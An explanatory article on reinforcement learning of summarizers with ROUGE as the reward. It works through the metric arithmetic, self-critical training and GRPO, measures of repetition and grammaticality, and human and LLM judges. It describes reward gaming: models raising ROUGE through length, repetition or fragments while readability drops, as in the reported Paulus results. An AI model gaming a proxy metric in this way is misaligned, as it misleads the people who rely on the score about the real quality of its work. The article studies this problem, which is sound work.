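# Do summaries trained to score well on ROUGE read better? Repetition, length and grammaticality after metric-based reinforcement learning

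## How a model is trained to raise its ROUGE score

In automatic summarization, a computer program writes a short version of a longer text, such as a headline for a news story or three sentences for a full article. Researchers usually judge these programs with ROUGE (Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation), a score based on how many words and phrases the program's output shares with a reference summary that a person wrote for the same text. A computer can count shared words almost instantly, whereas paying people to read thousands of summaries is slow and expensive.

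From 2015 on, researchers also used reinforcement learning to train models on ROUGE. In this family of methods, a model produces an attempt, receives a numerical reward for it, and changes so that attempts with high rewards become more likely. Using ROUGE as the reward raises the model's ROUGE score, but whether people find its summaries better to read depends a good deal on what ROUGE counts and which changes to a text easily raise the score.

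### Scoring a summary by hand

ROUGE-1 counts the single words that the output shares with the reference, and ROUGE-2 counts the shared pairs of neighbouring words. ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed. Each version gives a precision, a recall and an F1 score. Precision is the number of matches divided by the number of words (word pairs for ROUGE-2) in the output, and recall divides by the number in the reference instead. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only when both are high.

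Suppose the reference is "the council closed the bridge after the flood" (eight words) and a model writes "the flood closed the old bridge" (six words). Five of the model's words also appear in the reference ("the" twice, "flood", "closed" and "bridge"). So do two of its five pairs of adjacent words ("the flood" and "closed the"). The longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both, allowing gaps, is "the closed the bridge", which is four words long.

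| Score | Matches | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 5 | 5/6 = 0.833 | 5/8 = 0.625 | 0.714 |
| ROUGE-2 | 2 | 2/5 = 0.400 | 2/7 = 0.286 | 0.333 |
| ROUGE-L | 4 | 4/6 = 0.667 | 4/8 = 0.500 | 0.571 |

The model's sentence also misstates who closed the bridge. ROUGE-1 counts this error as one missing word, "council", and penalizes it as much as the missing "after".

Papers often multiply ROUGE scores by 100, so an F1 of 0.40 appears as 40. The scores also depend on the software package and its settings, which papers do not always report, so small differences between papers are hard to interpret.

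BLEU, the usual score for machine translation, is based on precision. It takes the geometric mean of the precisions for runs of one, two, three and four words, then multiplies it by a penalty if the output is shorter than the reference. A 40-word output against a 50-word reference keeps about 78% of its score. Longer outputs get no penalty because extra words that match nothing already lower the precision.

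### Maximum-likelihood training and its two gaps

Before any reinforcement learning, a summarizer normally goes through maximum-likelihood training. The model reads an article together with the opening words of its reference, and assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary as the next one. Training then raises the probability of the word that the reference really has in that place. With x for the article and w₁ … w_T for the words of the reference, the loss to minimize is

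L_ML = − Σ log p(w_t | w₁ … w_{t−1}, x)

If the model gives "bridge" a probability of 0.5 after "the council closed the", that word adds 0.69 to the loss. At a probability of 0.1 it adds 2.30.

Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, gave two reasons for going beyond this. One is that the model is never trained on its own output. During training, it predicts each word from the preceding words of the reference, which are always sensible. In use, it has to continue from its own words, and one odd choice creates a context that training never covered, where further errors accumulate. They called this exposure bias.

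The other reason is that the loss differs from the score later used for evaluation. Le, Cerisara and Gardent (2020), in *Quality of syntactic implication of RL-based sentence summarization*, call this the loss mismatch. Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, note that a summary can be worded and ordered in many valid ways. ROUGE allows for some of this variation, but the maximum-likelihood loss does not. For example, "after the flood the council closed the bridge" has the same eight words as the reference above, so its ROUGE-1 is 1.0, and six of its seven word pairs match. But maximum-likelihood training penalizes any probability the model puts on "after" as the first word, because this reference opens with "the".

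An intermediate fix already existed when Ranzato and colleagues wrote. It feeds the model some of its own words during training but keeps the reference's next word as the target. They noticed that this can train the model to repeat itself. If the reference is "I took a long walk" and the model has so far produced "I took a walk", the target for the next position is "walk" again. On their headline-generation task, this fix scored a ROUGE-2 of 12.18, slightly below the 13.01 of plain maximum-likelihood training, but their experiment does not show whether the repeated targets caused the difference.

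### Self-critical training, step by step

ROUGE is hard to train on directly because it is a count. Changing one word's probability from 0.50 to 0.51 usually leaves the output and its score unchanged, so ordinary gradient training has no gradient to follow. Ranzato and colleagues avoided this problem with an older algorithm called REINFORCE. The model writes a whole text by drawing each word at random according to its probabilities. Training then scores the text and changes its probability in proportion to the score. This works with any score, because the score doesn't need to be differentiable.

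In "Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks", reinforcement learning from an untrained model never worked within a reasonable time, because random text drawn from a vocabulary of around ten thousand words almost never scores anything. The model was therefore trained with maximum likelihood first. Reinforcement learning was then applied to only the last two or three words of each headline, then to a few more, until it covered the whole headline. Later work on summaries also relies on maximum-likelihood training to keep the search manageable.

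Another drawback of training on the raw score is that ROUGE is never negative, so a plain update would make every sampled text more likely, even the bad ones, though by less. Subtracting a baseline, an estimate of the model's usual score, fixes this. As long as the baseline does not depend on the sampled text, subtracting it leaves the average direction of the updates unchanged and can make them much less noisy. Ranzato and colleagues trained a small extra predictor to supply the baseline. *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning* (Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues, 2016) uses a simpler baseline, the score of the text the model would normally produce. Paulus and colleagues, and later Le and colleagues, applied this method to summaries.

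With made-up rewards, one step for one article goes like this:

1. The model writes a summary by taking the most likely word at every position (the greedy output). Compared with the reference, it scores 0.30.
2. The model writes another summary of the same article, this time drawing each word at random according to its probabilities. It scores 0.36.
3. The difference is 0.36 − 0.30 = +0.06.
4. The update treats the sampled summary as if it were a reference, but multiplies the size of the change by 0.06. The words of the sampled summary become somewhat more likely.

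Had the sample scored 0.25, the difference would have been −0.05 and its words would have become less likely. As a loss to minimize, in the form Paulus and colleagues use, this is

L_RL = (r(greedy) − r(sampled)) × Σ log p(sampled word)

where r is the reward and the sum runs over the sampled summary.

All the words in the sampled summary share that one difference. In the example, a word to which the model had given a probability of 0.2 has its internal score pushed up by 0.06 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.048, and a word at 0.9 by 0.06 × 0.1 = 0.006, whether or not that word raised the ROUGE score. If the sample beat the greedy output because it named the right city, but it also contained a clumsy repetition, the repetition becomes more likely too. Over many thousands of samples such accidents should largely cancel, since the repetition will also turn up in samples that score below the greedy output,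 and the remaining push favors whatever goes together with a higher ROUGE. A quality of the text that has no bearing on ROUGE gets no steady push in either direction, so this loss does not stop it from drifting.

### The mixed objective

Paulus and colleagues saw this danger and warned that a model can game a score of this kind, raising it without any gain in readability or relevance. Their remedy was to keep maximum-likelihood training running alongside:

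L_mixed = γ L_RL + (1 − γ) L_ML

The weight γ sets the balance between the reinforcement-learning and maximum-likelihood losses. It also has to compensate for the two losses being quite different in size, so a γ close to 1 need not mean that reinforcement learning dominates. The hypothesis behind including the maximum-likelihood loss was that it in effect teaches the model which words plausibly follow which, and that this is closer to readability than overlap with a reference is.

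Le and colleagues found a more basic reason to mix the two losses. They steadily raised the weight on the reinforcement-learning loss during training. When it reached 1, which removed the maximum-likelihood term, their headline model lost what it had learned and its output degenerated. They then capped the weight at 0.82 for the plain model and 0.4 for the version with added grammatical information. However, Paulus and colleagues trained one of their summarizers on the reinforcement-learning loss alone, and its ROUGE score held up well.

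### GRPO: a group average as the baseline

Recent language models mostly learn from rewards through other algorithms, including group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a close relative of self-critical training. The link is easiest to see in *A Better Variant of Self-Critical Sequence Training* (Luo, 2020), a paper on image captioning that dropped the greedy output, sampled five captions per image, and compared each caption's reward with the average of the other four. The change made the updates less noisy and raised the scores slightly. Luo still called the baseline "self-critical" because it comes from the model's own output.

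*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning that introduced GRPO, uses the average of the whole group and then divides by the group's standard deviation:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Say a model writes five summaries of one article and they score 0.36, 0.33, 0.30, 0.27 and 0.24. The mean is 0.30, so the best summary is again 0.06 ahead. Dividing that lead by the standard deviation, about 0.042, gives an advantage of 1.41. Every word in the summary gets this value, just as every word got 0.06 before.

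Because of the division, the best summary's advantage would still be 1.41 if the gaps between the ROUGE scores were ten times smaller, with scores running from 0.306 down to 0.294. So when all the attempts at an article are about equally good, one extra matched word in a long summary can change the model as much as a real difference in content would on another article.

GRPO is appealing mostly for practical reasons. PPO, the method it adapts, trains a second network, typically about as large as the model itself, to estimate the baseline. GRPO needs only more samples. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per question, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that large groups are common because an output's value depends entirely on the other outputs for the same prompt. But groups can be small. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*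 (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2025) used groups of four, with ROUGE-L as one of its rewards.

GRPO also limits how much a single update can gain by changing a word's probability, and it adds a penalty when the model moves away from an earlier copy of itself. The penalty has a similar effect to the maximum-likelihood term in the mixed objective, but instead of making the model write more like the references, it keeps the model close to the way it already wrote. This works well if the model wrote well to begin with.

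Output length also affects the GRPO update. The *DeepSeekMath* version averages the update over the words in each output, so each word in a below-average output of 100 words is penalized half as much as each word in an equally bad output of 50.

### What the F1 score rewards

All of these algorithms do roughly the same thing with the reward, so what a model learns depends heavily on which changes to a text increase it. For F1 this is simple to work out. Call the number of matches m, the length of the output c and the length of the reference r. Precision is m/c and recall is m/r, and the formula for F1 reduces to

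F1 = 2m / (c + r)

Adding one word that has a probability p of matching changes the expected score to 2(m + p) / (c + r + 1). This is higher than the old score, 2m / (c + r), whenever p is greater than m / (c + r), so adding a word raises the score on average if its chance of matching is more than half the old F1.

If a 50-word summary has 20 matches against a 50-word reference, its F1 is 0.400. Adding a word raises the expected F1 if the word's chance of matching is above 0.2, so a word with a one-in-four chance is worth adding.

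| Change to the summary | Matches | Length | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 50 | 0.400 |
| Add one word that matches | 21 | 51 | 0.416 |
| Add one word that does not match | 20 | 51 | 0.396 |
| Add ten words, of which three match | 23 | 60 | 0.418 |
| Repeat five words that the reference has only once | 20 | 55 | 0.381 |
| Delete one word that does not match | 20 | 49 | 0.404 |

A hit raises the score about four times as much as a miss lowers it. In the fourth row, the summary is a fifth longer and its score has gone up, even though seven of the ten new words are misses.

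The rule has a counterpart in the theory of classifiers, programs that sort items into yes and no. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, showed that a classifier with accurate probabilities does best by answering yes whenever the probability of a yes exceeds half of the best achievable F1. *An interpretable alternative to the F1 measure* (2023) reaches the same result by writing F1 as twice the number of matches divided by the sum of the two sizes. Lipton and colleagues also showed that a classifier with no information does best by answering yes to everything. Something similar holds for summaries. The worse a model is at guessing the reference, the lower the chance of a match an extra word needs to raise the score. At an F1 of 0.2, a word with a one-in-ten chance of matching is enough to break even.

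If the score is precision alone, adding a word raises the expected score only if its probability of matching is above the current precision. In the example that threshold is 0.4, twice the threshold for F1. Recall alone has no threshold, so adding any word that might match raises the expected score. Le and colleagues therefore chose F1 as their reward, to get summaries as concise as the references. The arithmetic for ROUGE-2 is the same but uses pairs of words, and the threshold is usually lower because pairs match less often. For ROUGE-L, a new word counts as a match only if it lengthens the longest shared sequence.

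A badly balanced formula can also make texts too short. In *Optimizing for Sentence-Level BLEU+1 Yields Short Translations*, Nakov, Guzmán and Vogel (2012) attributed their short translations partly to a single-sentence version of BLEU that raised the precision part of the score but left the penalty for short outputs unchanged.

ROUGE counts matches for a word only up to the number of times it appears in the reference. If the reference contains "bridge" once, a second "bridge" in the output matches nothing. A second "the" will probably match, since most references contain several. In the example, a single unmatched repetition lowers F1 only from 0.400 to 0.396, the same drop as for any other unmatched word, though a reader may find the repetition far more annoying than a superfluous adjective.

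The formula has no term for grammar. Shuffling "the flood closed the old bridge" into "bridge the closed flood the old" leaves ROUGE-1 at 0.714. Lin (2004) described the versions that count longer units as estimating fluency, and here they do penalize the shuffling, with ROUGE-2 dropping to zero and ROUGE-L to 0.429. But Lin's own example shows a limit of ROUGE-2. Against the reference "police killed the gunman", the sentences "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" have the same ROUGE-2, because each shares only the pair "the gunman". ROUGE-L is higher for the first sentence, which matches three words of the reference in order, while the second matches two.

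Matching longer units also fails to reward a good summary written in different words. In the council bridge example, the fragment "the council closed the bridge after the" breaks off mid-phrase but gets 0.933 on ROUGE-1, the same on ROUGE-L and nearly as much on ROUGE-2. "Officials shut the crossing because of high water" is a good summary, but it gets only 0.125 on ROUGE-1, for the word "the", and 0 on ROUGE-2.

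This arithmetic shows which outputs would raise the score, but a model will not necessarily learn to produce them. After maximum-likelihood training, a model samples mostly ordinary sentences, so reinforcement learning chooses largely among texts that are already readable. The model can also raise ROUGE as intended, by picking the same facts as the writer of the reference. Experiments are needed to find out how much a given model picks better facts and how much it learns to produce the outputs that the arithmetic favors.

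The headline-generation experiment by Ranzato and colleagues gave an early sign that gains in ROUGE need not carry over even to BLEU, which also counts words shared with a reference. Training with ROUGE-2 recall as the reward raised that score from 13.01 to 16.22 but lowered BLEU from 8.16 to 5.80. Training on BLEU instead raised both, BLEU to 9.32 and ROUGE-2 to 15.1. BLEU penalizes extra words and recall does not, which may explain the asymmetry.

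## How repetition, length, word classes and grammaticality are measured

An overlap score can rise without any gain for the reader, so Le and colleagues also counted repeated words in their headlines, grouped the headlines by length, compared their mix of word classes with that of the references, and asked people to rate relevance and grammaticality. Each measure has limitations, and some matter a good deal when training has changed the length or style of the output.

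### Repetition

The simplest count takes the number of words in a text and subtracts the number of different words:

r(X) = len(X) − len(set(X))

For a news story about the telecommunications company Ericsson, the maximum-likelihood model wrote "ericsson to sell its its to sell its". That is eight words but only four different ones, so r is 4. The reference, "ericsson sells relay production to unk 's unk corp", has nine words, eight of them different, so r is 1. Le and colleagues compare the two through a repetition rate that they took from earlier work on translation:

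rate = (1 + r(output)) / (1 + r(reference))

Here this gives 5/2 = 2.5. Adding 1 above and below the line avoids division by zero when the reference repeats nothing.

The one repeat in this reference may not be real. "Unk" stands for any word outside the model's vocabulary, so its two occurrences could well be different names, in which case the rate would be 5. The reference also affects the score of an output without repeats. For the same story, the model trained with reinforcement learning wrote "ericsson reaches basic agreement to sell relay production", which repeats nothing. Its rate is 0.5, but it would be 1 against a reference without repeats, so a rate below 1 doesn't mean the text is especially good. The published formula adds up the rates of all outputs instead of averaging them, so totals are comparable only between sets of the same size.

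Another common measure is the share of word pairs or triples in a text that repeat an earlier one. In the table, every occurrence after the first counts as a repeat.

| Text | Repeated words | Repeated pairs | Repeated triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| ericsson to sell its its to sell its | 4 of 8 (50%) | 2 of 7 (29%) | 1 of 6 (17%) |
| atlantis atlantis separated from mir space station | 1 of 7 (14%) | 0 of 6 | 0 of 5 |
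| the council closed the bridge after the flood | 2 of 8 (25%) | 0 of 7 | 0 of 6 |
| the council closed the bridge after the flood. the flood damaged the road to the school | 6 of 16 (38%) | 1 of 15 (7%) | 0 of 14 |

The second text is another headline from the maximum-likelihood model. By the plain count, it is less repetitive than the good sentence about the council, because ordinary English often repeats "the". Against a reference like "council closes bridge after flood", the council sentence would even get a repetition rate of 3, worse than the Ericsson headline. Counting pairs and triples leaves out most of these harmless repeats, but it also misses the doubled "atlantis", because no pair of words occurs twice in that text.

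The last row shows the effect of length. Its two sentences each have 25% repeated words, but together they have 38%, because more of the words in a longer text have already appeared. So a model that learns to write longer summaries will usually look more repetitive, even if it never repeats a word or phrase by mistake, and a model that learns to drop articles will look less repetitive. Leaving function words (articles, prepositions, pronouns and the like) out of the count would solve this, but it would also miss three of the four repeats in the Ericsson headline. None of these counts detects a fact that a summary gives twice in different words.

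### Length

Average output length shows whether training changed how much a model writes, but it can hide variation between articles. A model that writes four words for half of the articles and twelve for the other half has the same average as one that always writes eight.

Le and colleagues grouped the headlines by the length of the generated text and computed ROUGE within each group. This shows whether a model gets worse when it writes more, but the long headlines of two models belong to different articles. A model that writes more than ten words only when the article is easy to summarize will look good at long headlines for that reason alone. Grouping by the length of the reference would keep the articles the same, but the outputs could then differ in length.

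A length-matched comparison shows which model writes better summaries at a given length. It does not account for how long each model's summaries normally are, which also affects readers.

Sun, Shapira and colleagues (2019), in *How to Compare Summarizers without Target Length?*, measured how much of a ROUGE score comes from length alone. They had four summarizers, one of which picked sentences at random, write summaries of different lengths for the same CNN and Daily Mail articles. ROUGE F1 rose steeply with length at first and then declined slowly, and no summarizer gained anything beyond about 100 words. The 16 published systems they re-examined averaged between 43 and 85 words, a range in which ROUGE F1 still rises with length. Over that range, the random summarizer's ROUGE-1 rose from 24.5 to 29.6 solely because its summaries were longer.

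To correct for length, they divide a system's F1 by the F1 of the random summarizer at the same average length. A common baseline that copies the first three sentences of the article scores 40.1 with 85 words, while a system that extracts sentences and then compresses them scores 36.2 with 43 words. After the division, the compressed summaries score higher, at 1.47 against 1.35 for the baseline. This correction favors short summaries, which can more easily beat a random selection by a wide margin. Human judgments are not entirely free of length effects either, since readers in a small trial by Sun and colleagues also rated longer summaries as more informative.

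The effect is at least as strong for headlines. Schumann, Mou and colleagues (2020), in *Discrete Optimization for Unsupervised Sentence Summarization with Word-Level Extraction*, used the same dataset as Le and colleagues, in which the references average about eight words. The standard baseline copies the first eight words of the source sentence. Copying the first 18 words instead raised ROUGE-1 F1 by 4.2 points, even though the output was more than twice as long as the reference. This fits the threshold from the F1 arithmetic, because when F1 is low, even a word that is unlikely to match the reference is worth adding. The average output length of published systems for the task ranged from 9 to 15 words, and Schumann and colleagues recommend comparing systems only within the same length bracket. A gain of two or three ROUGE points in a reinforcement-learning experiment is therefore hard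 to interpret unless the paper also gives the output lengths.

### Word classes

A part-of-speech tagger is a program that labels every word in a text as a noun, verb, adjective and so on. From its labels one can compute what percentage of the words belongs to each class. If p_k is the percentage for class k in the outputs, q_k the percentage in the references, and K the number of classes, the mean squared error is

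error = (1/K) × Σ (p_k − q_k)²

In a simplified example with three word classes, the references contain 50% nouns, 15% verbs and 35% other words, and the outputs contain 44%, 18% and 38%. The differences are −6, 3 and 3 percentage points, so the mean squared error is (36 + 9 + 9) / 3 = 18.

Le and colleagues used nine word classes. Because the gaps are squared, one large gap can dominate the result, and in their maximum-likelihood model, symbols accounted for more than half of the total. Rare classes have little effect. For example, determiners (words like "the" and "a") made up 1.5% of the words in their references, so omitting them entirely would add only about 0.25 to a model's error.

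The error can reveal a broad change in style, such as a model starting to drop verbs, but a low error does not show that the sentences are well formed. Like ROUGE-1, the formula ignores word order, so shuffling the words in a sentence leaves its shares unchanged. The shares are also computed over the whole test set, so headlines with too many nouns can cancel out headlines with too few.

Headline models are scored against reference headlines, which are themselves unusual English. Benton, Li and Malioutov (2021), in *Cross-Register Projection for Headline Part of Speech Tagging*, found that headlines have far fewer determiners and more proper names than ordinary web text, and almost no pronouns. A model that matches these proportions of word classes is closer to headline style, but not necessarily more grammatical.

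Taggers also make more mistakes on such text. The tagger that Benton and colleagues trained on web text labeled 95.4% of words correctly in web text but only 92.1% in headlines, and it labeled every word correctly in just 61% of headlines. The three people who annotated each headline agreed on every label in only 71% of cases. If the tagger makes the same mistakes on outputs and references, much of the error cancels out when the two are compared, but less of it does when the outputs contain broken sentences and the references do not.

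The closest evidence on tagging ungrammatical text comes from people learning English. *Universal Dependencies for Learner English* (2016) provides learners' sentences with hand-checked labels, both as written and after correction. Tagging accuracy was 5 to 7 percentage points lower on words marked as errors than on other words, and it fell as a sentence contained more errors. Over whole texts, accuracy was at most about one point lower than on the corrected versions. The right label is sometimes a matter of convention. In "they do not sale them", the annotators labeled "sale" as a verb because the learner evidently meant "sell". Learners' errors differ from a summarizer's, but these results suggest that a few clumsy outputs will not make the word-class shares unreliable, while the shares may mean very little for a model whose output is mostly ungrammatical.

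### Asking people to rate the text

For grammaticality and readability the usual method is to ask people. Many later studies took their questions from the Document Understanding Conferences (DUC), a series of summarization evaluations that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology organized in the 2000s. Dang, in *Overview of DUC 2006*, lists five qualities that assessors rated from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good):

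- Grammaticality: no formatting or capitalization errors, fragments or missing parts that make the text hard to read.
- Non-redundancy: no unnecessary repetition of sentences, facts or full names.
- Referential clarity: the reader can tell who or what each pronoun and noun phrase refers to.
- Focus: every sentence relates to the rest of the summary.
- Structure and coherence: the sentences build on one another instead of forming a heap of related information.

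It makes sense to rate non-redundancy and grammaticality separately, because a single "readability" rating would blend them. One system in 2006 averaged 4.50 for non-redundancy, among the best scores, and 1.38 for grammaticality, by far the worst.

The same evaluation gives a rough idea of how many ratings are needed. Each system had 50 summaries, and one assessor rated all the summaries on a given topic. The top nine systems had average grammaticality scores between 3.96 and 4.62, and a test that corrected for the hundreds of pairs being compared found no significant differences among them. Comparing only two systems takes fewer ratings. If ratings are independent and have a standard deviation of one point, a standard test with 50 ratings per system will usually detect a true difference of 0.6 points but will miss a difference of 0.4 points about half the time.

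Instead of giving points, annotators can rank several summaries of the same article. Steen and Markert tried both methods on the output of four summarizers and on the references, with 100 articles and 60 annotators, in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (2021). They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Annotators agreed more on coherence when they ranked summaries (alpha 0.43) than when they rated them on a seven-point scale (0.22). For repetition, they agreed less when ranking (0.18) than when rating (0.27). Most of the summaries had no repetition, and since annotators could not declare a tie, they had to order them more or less arbitrarily.

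All of these values are low. But when Steen and Markert split their data into halves that shared neither annotators nor articles, the five systems' average scores correlated at 0.91 or more between the halves. Enough annotators can therefore rank systems reliably even if they disagree about individual summaries. Average scores matter more than individual ones for judging whether reinforcement learning improved a model.

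### Why 150 ratings can be worth much less

A typical study has three annotators rate the same 50 summaries from each system, then wrongly treats the results as 150 independent ratings.

Three ratings of the same summary tell us less about a model than single ratings of three summaries, because they all depend on how good that one summary happened to be. Suppose the true quality of a model's summaries has a variance of 0.5, and annotators add random noise with a variance of 0.5. Rating 50 summaries three times each gives an average with a variance of 0.5/50 + 0.5/150 = 0.0133. Rating 150 summaries once each takes the same number of ratings and gives a variance of 1/150 = 0.0067, half as much. Steen and Markert found the same advantage in their data, and advise against repeated ratings when the aim is to compare systems.

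The other reason is that annotators have tastes. Some are stricter than others, and some prefer the style of one system. If three annotators each arbitrarily prefer one of two equally good systems, all three will prefer the same one in a quarter of studies. Having them rate more summaries only makes their shared preference look more certain. Steen and Markert simulated studies of equally good systems, with 100 articles and three ratings per summary. Standard tests should have given a false positive 5% of the time, but gave one about 40% of the time when the same three annotators did all the rating. A suitable mixed-effects model, which estimates each annotator's leanings, avoids the problem, but with so few annotators it has little power to detect real differences.

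Steen and Markert looked at 95 rating studies from 2017 to 2019 and found that only 26 described their design in full. In almost all of those 26, a few annotators judged everything. Le and colleagues had three annotators rate 50 samples on a scale from 0 to 5, so their confidence intervals are probably too narrow. This matters more for small differences between models than for large ones.

### SummEval: does ROUGE track rated fluency?

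The best-known collection of such ratings is *SummEval*, by Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues. Three experts and five crowd workers rated the output of 16 summarizers on 100 news articles, scoring coherence, consistency with the source, fluency and relevance from 1 to 5. The definition of fluency concerns individual sentences and is close to the DUC definition of grammaticality.

Agreement was 0.49 among the crowd workers and 0.41 among the experts. The experts then reviewed the cases where they differed by more than two points, this time seeing each other's scores, and their agreement rose to 0.71. Presumably they corrected some mistakes and in other cases deferred to each other. The experts' scores had practically no correlation with the crowd workers' scores. For example, one summary contained the phrase "the incident was caught on camera camera camera". The experts gave it 1.7 for fluency,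 but the crowd workers gave it 2.8 and marked down its factual consistency instead.

Fabbri and colleagues used the expert ratings to check how well automatic scores rank the systems. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of system pairs that two scores put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite order.

| Automatic measure | Tau with rated fluency |
|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.52 |
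| ROUGE-2 | 0.48 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.26 |
| Output length | 0.26 |
| Share of repeated words | −0.07 |
| Share of repeated word pairs | −0.24 |
| Share of repeated word triples | −0.02 |

A tau of 0.52 means that ROUGE-1 and the experts order about three quarters of the pairs the same way. ROUGE-L, which is supposed to reflect readability because it accounts for word order, did no better than counting the words. Repeated pairs correlated more strongly with relevance (−0.46) than with fluency, probably because annotators were instructed to penalize redundancy under relevance.

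These figures make ROUGE look better as a training reward than it is. Fabbri and colleagues computed it against eleven references per article, whereas a model in training usually has one. More importantly, a correlation across existing systems does not show what happens when a model is trained to raise the score. Two of the rated summarizers were trained partly by reinforcement learning. Their ROUGE-1 scores were almost the same, 39.9 and 40.2, but their fluency ratings were 3.65, the lowest of all, and 4.86. The two differ in more than their rewards, but a summarizer with a ROUGE-1 of about 40 can evidently write either very fluent or rather poor sentences.

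### Automatic scores for grammar

Some programs estimate grammaticality without any reference. One type uses the probabilities that a language model gives to the words of a text. Schumann and colleagues scored the fluency of headlines this way, using the inverse of perplexity. In its basic form, perplexity is

perplexity = (1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_n))^(1/n)

where p₁ … p_n are the probabilities of the n words in their context. Four words with probabilities 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.5 have a perplexity of 3.8. If the third word is instead a rare name with a probability of 0.001, the perplexity rises to 11.9, although the grammar is just as good. The score also depends on what the language model has read. Training it on headlines, as Schumann and colleagues did, makes it reward headline style.

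An acceptability classifier measures grammaticality more directly. It is trained on sentences that people have labeled as acceptable or unacceptable English, and it estimates the probability that a new sentence is acceptable. Its estimates are less reliable for text that differs from its training sentences. For example, a classifier trained on full sentences may mark a normal headline as unacceptable because it lacks an article. A classifier that scores each sentence separately also cannot detect that a summary contains the same sentence twice.

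### LLM judges

Researchers now often have a large language model do the rating, but these judges have had difficulty rating the fluency of summaries. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 rate the SummEval summaries. The models' agreement with the experts, again measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was between 0.48 and 0.64 for coherence, consistency and relevance. For fluency, it was −0.42 for Gemma and −0.11 for Qwen, which is worse than chance.

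Alpha makes the judges look worse than they are. The experts' median fluency rating was 5 for 86% of the summaries, and when ratings vary this little, alpha falls sharply if a judge is slightly stricter. Suppose the experts give nine summaries a 5 and one a 4, while the judge gives the nine a 4 and the last one a 3. They agree on which summary is worst, but alpha with squared differences is −0.40. In the actual data, the rank correlation between judges and experts was still modestly positive. A judge that is uniformly one point too strict also doesn't distort a comparison of a model before and after training.

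The judges may be strict partly because the rubric asked for text without formatting problems, and the SummEval summaries are all in lower case. Haldar and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the judges' internal activations to predict the expert ratings, and these reached an alpha of about 0.6 on fluency. So the activations contain usable information about fluency, much of which isn't reflected in the judges' scores.

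Other tests on SummEval had similar results. *SLMJury* (2026) compared smaller models as judges and found that most matched human ratings less well on fluency than on the other three qualities. The best judge's rank correlation with the human ratings was 0.42 for fluency and 0.62 for coherence. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) gave three models the same summaries and prompts three times, and each model's fluency scores agreed poorly between runs. Turning off the randomness in the models' answers made the scores repeatable but lowered their agreement with people. The experts reached an alpha of only 0.59 on fluency, so there is limited agreement for a judge to match.

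Results also depend on what the judge is told to look for. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) compared the instructions in three papers that tested LLM judges on SummEval fluency. One paper used the original definition but labeled the bottom of the scale "disfluency", a term for a speech disorder. Another made up its own definition, and the third gave no definition.

Outside SummEval, agreement on fluency varies. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), a study of methods for steering what a language model writes about, reports sufficient agreement between people and an LLM judge on fluency. Such steering can visibly damage the text, which probably makes good and bad outputs easier to tell apart than in SummEval. In *A French OSCE Dialogue Dataset and Controllable Virtual Patient System* (2026), pairs of people rated simulated doctor-patient conversations and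 agreed on fluency no better than chance, but with only 12 dialogues this is weak evidence.

To compare texts from before and after training, it is often easier to show the judge both and ask which is more fluent. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) uses a prompt that instructs the judge to ignore false claims, missing content and a casual tone, to count corrupted markup but not well-formed lists as a defect, and to declare a tie if both texts are about equally fluent. The tie option matters for summaries because most sentences will be grammatical both before and after most kinds of training.

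## Long news summaries with higher ROUGE and lower readability

Paulus and colleagues tested ROUGE as a reward on news stories from CNN and the Daily Mail. As reference summaries, they used the few highlight sentences that the websites print with each story. They cut stories off at 800 tokens (words and punctuation marks) and references at 100, which left an average of 632 tokens per story and 53 per reference. A 53-token summary is several times as long as a headline, and long enough to start well and get worse later.

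### Three models and their readers

All three models in the study use the same kind of neural network, which writes a summary one word at a time and can copy names and rare words from the story. Paulus and colleagues trained the first model with maximum likelihood on 286,817 stories. Starting from the best version of that model, they trained a second on the ROUGE-L reward alone, using self-critical training, and a third on the mixed objective, which combines that reward with the maximum-likelihood loss.

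They then picked 100 test stories at random. Crowd workers saw each story with the reference and the models' summaries side by side, without knowing which was which. Five workers scored each summary from 1 to 10 for readability (how well written it is) and, separately, for relevance (how well it captures the important parts of the story).

| Training | ROUGE-1 | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
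| Maximum likelihood | 38.30 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward alone | 41.16 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Mixed objective | 39.87 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

Compared with maximum-likelihood training, training on the reward alone raised ROUGE-1 by 2.86 points and lowered readability by 2.58 points on a ten-point scale. The mixed objective kept a little more than half of the ROUGE gain, and its summaries were rated slightly better than those of the maximum-likelihood model. The model with the highest ROUGE-1 score was therefore the one readers rated least readable. The paper's abstract reports a ROUGE-1 score of 41.16 and says that human evaluation found higher-quality summaries, without making clear that the score belongs to the reward-only model and the better ratings to the mixed one.

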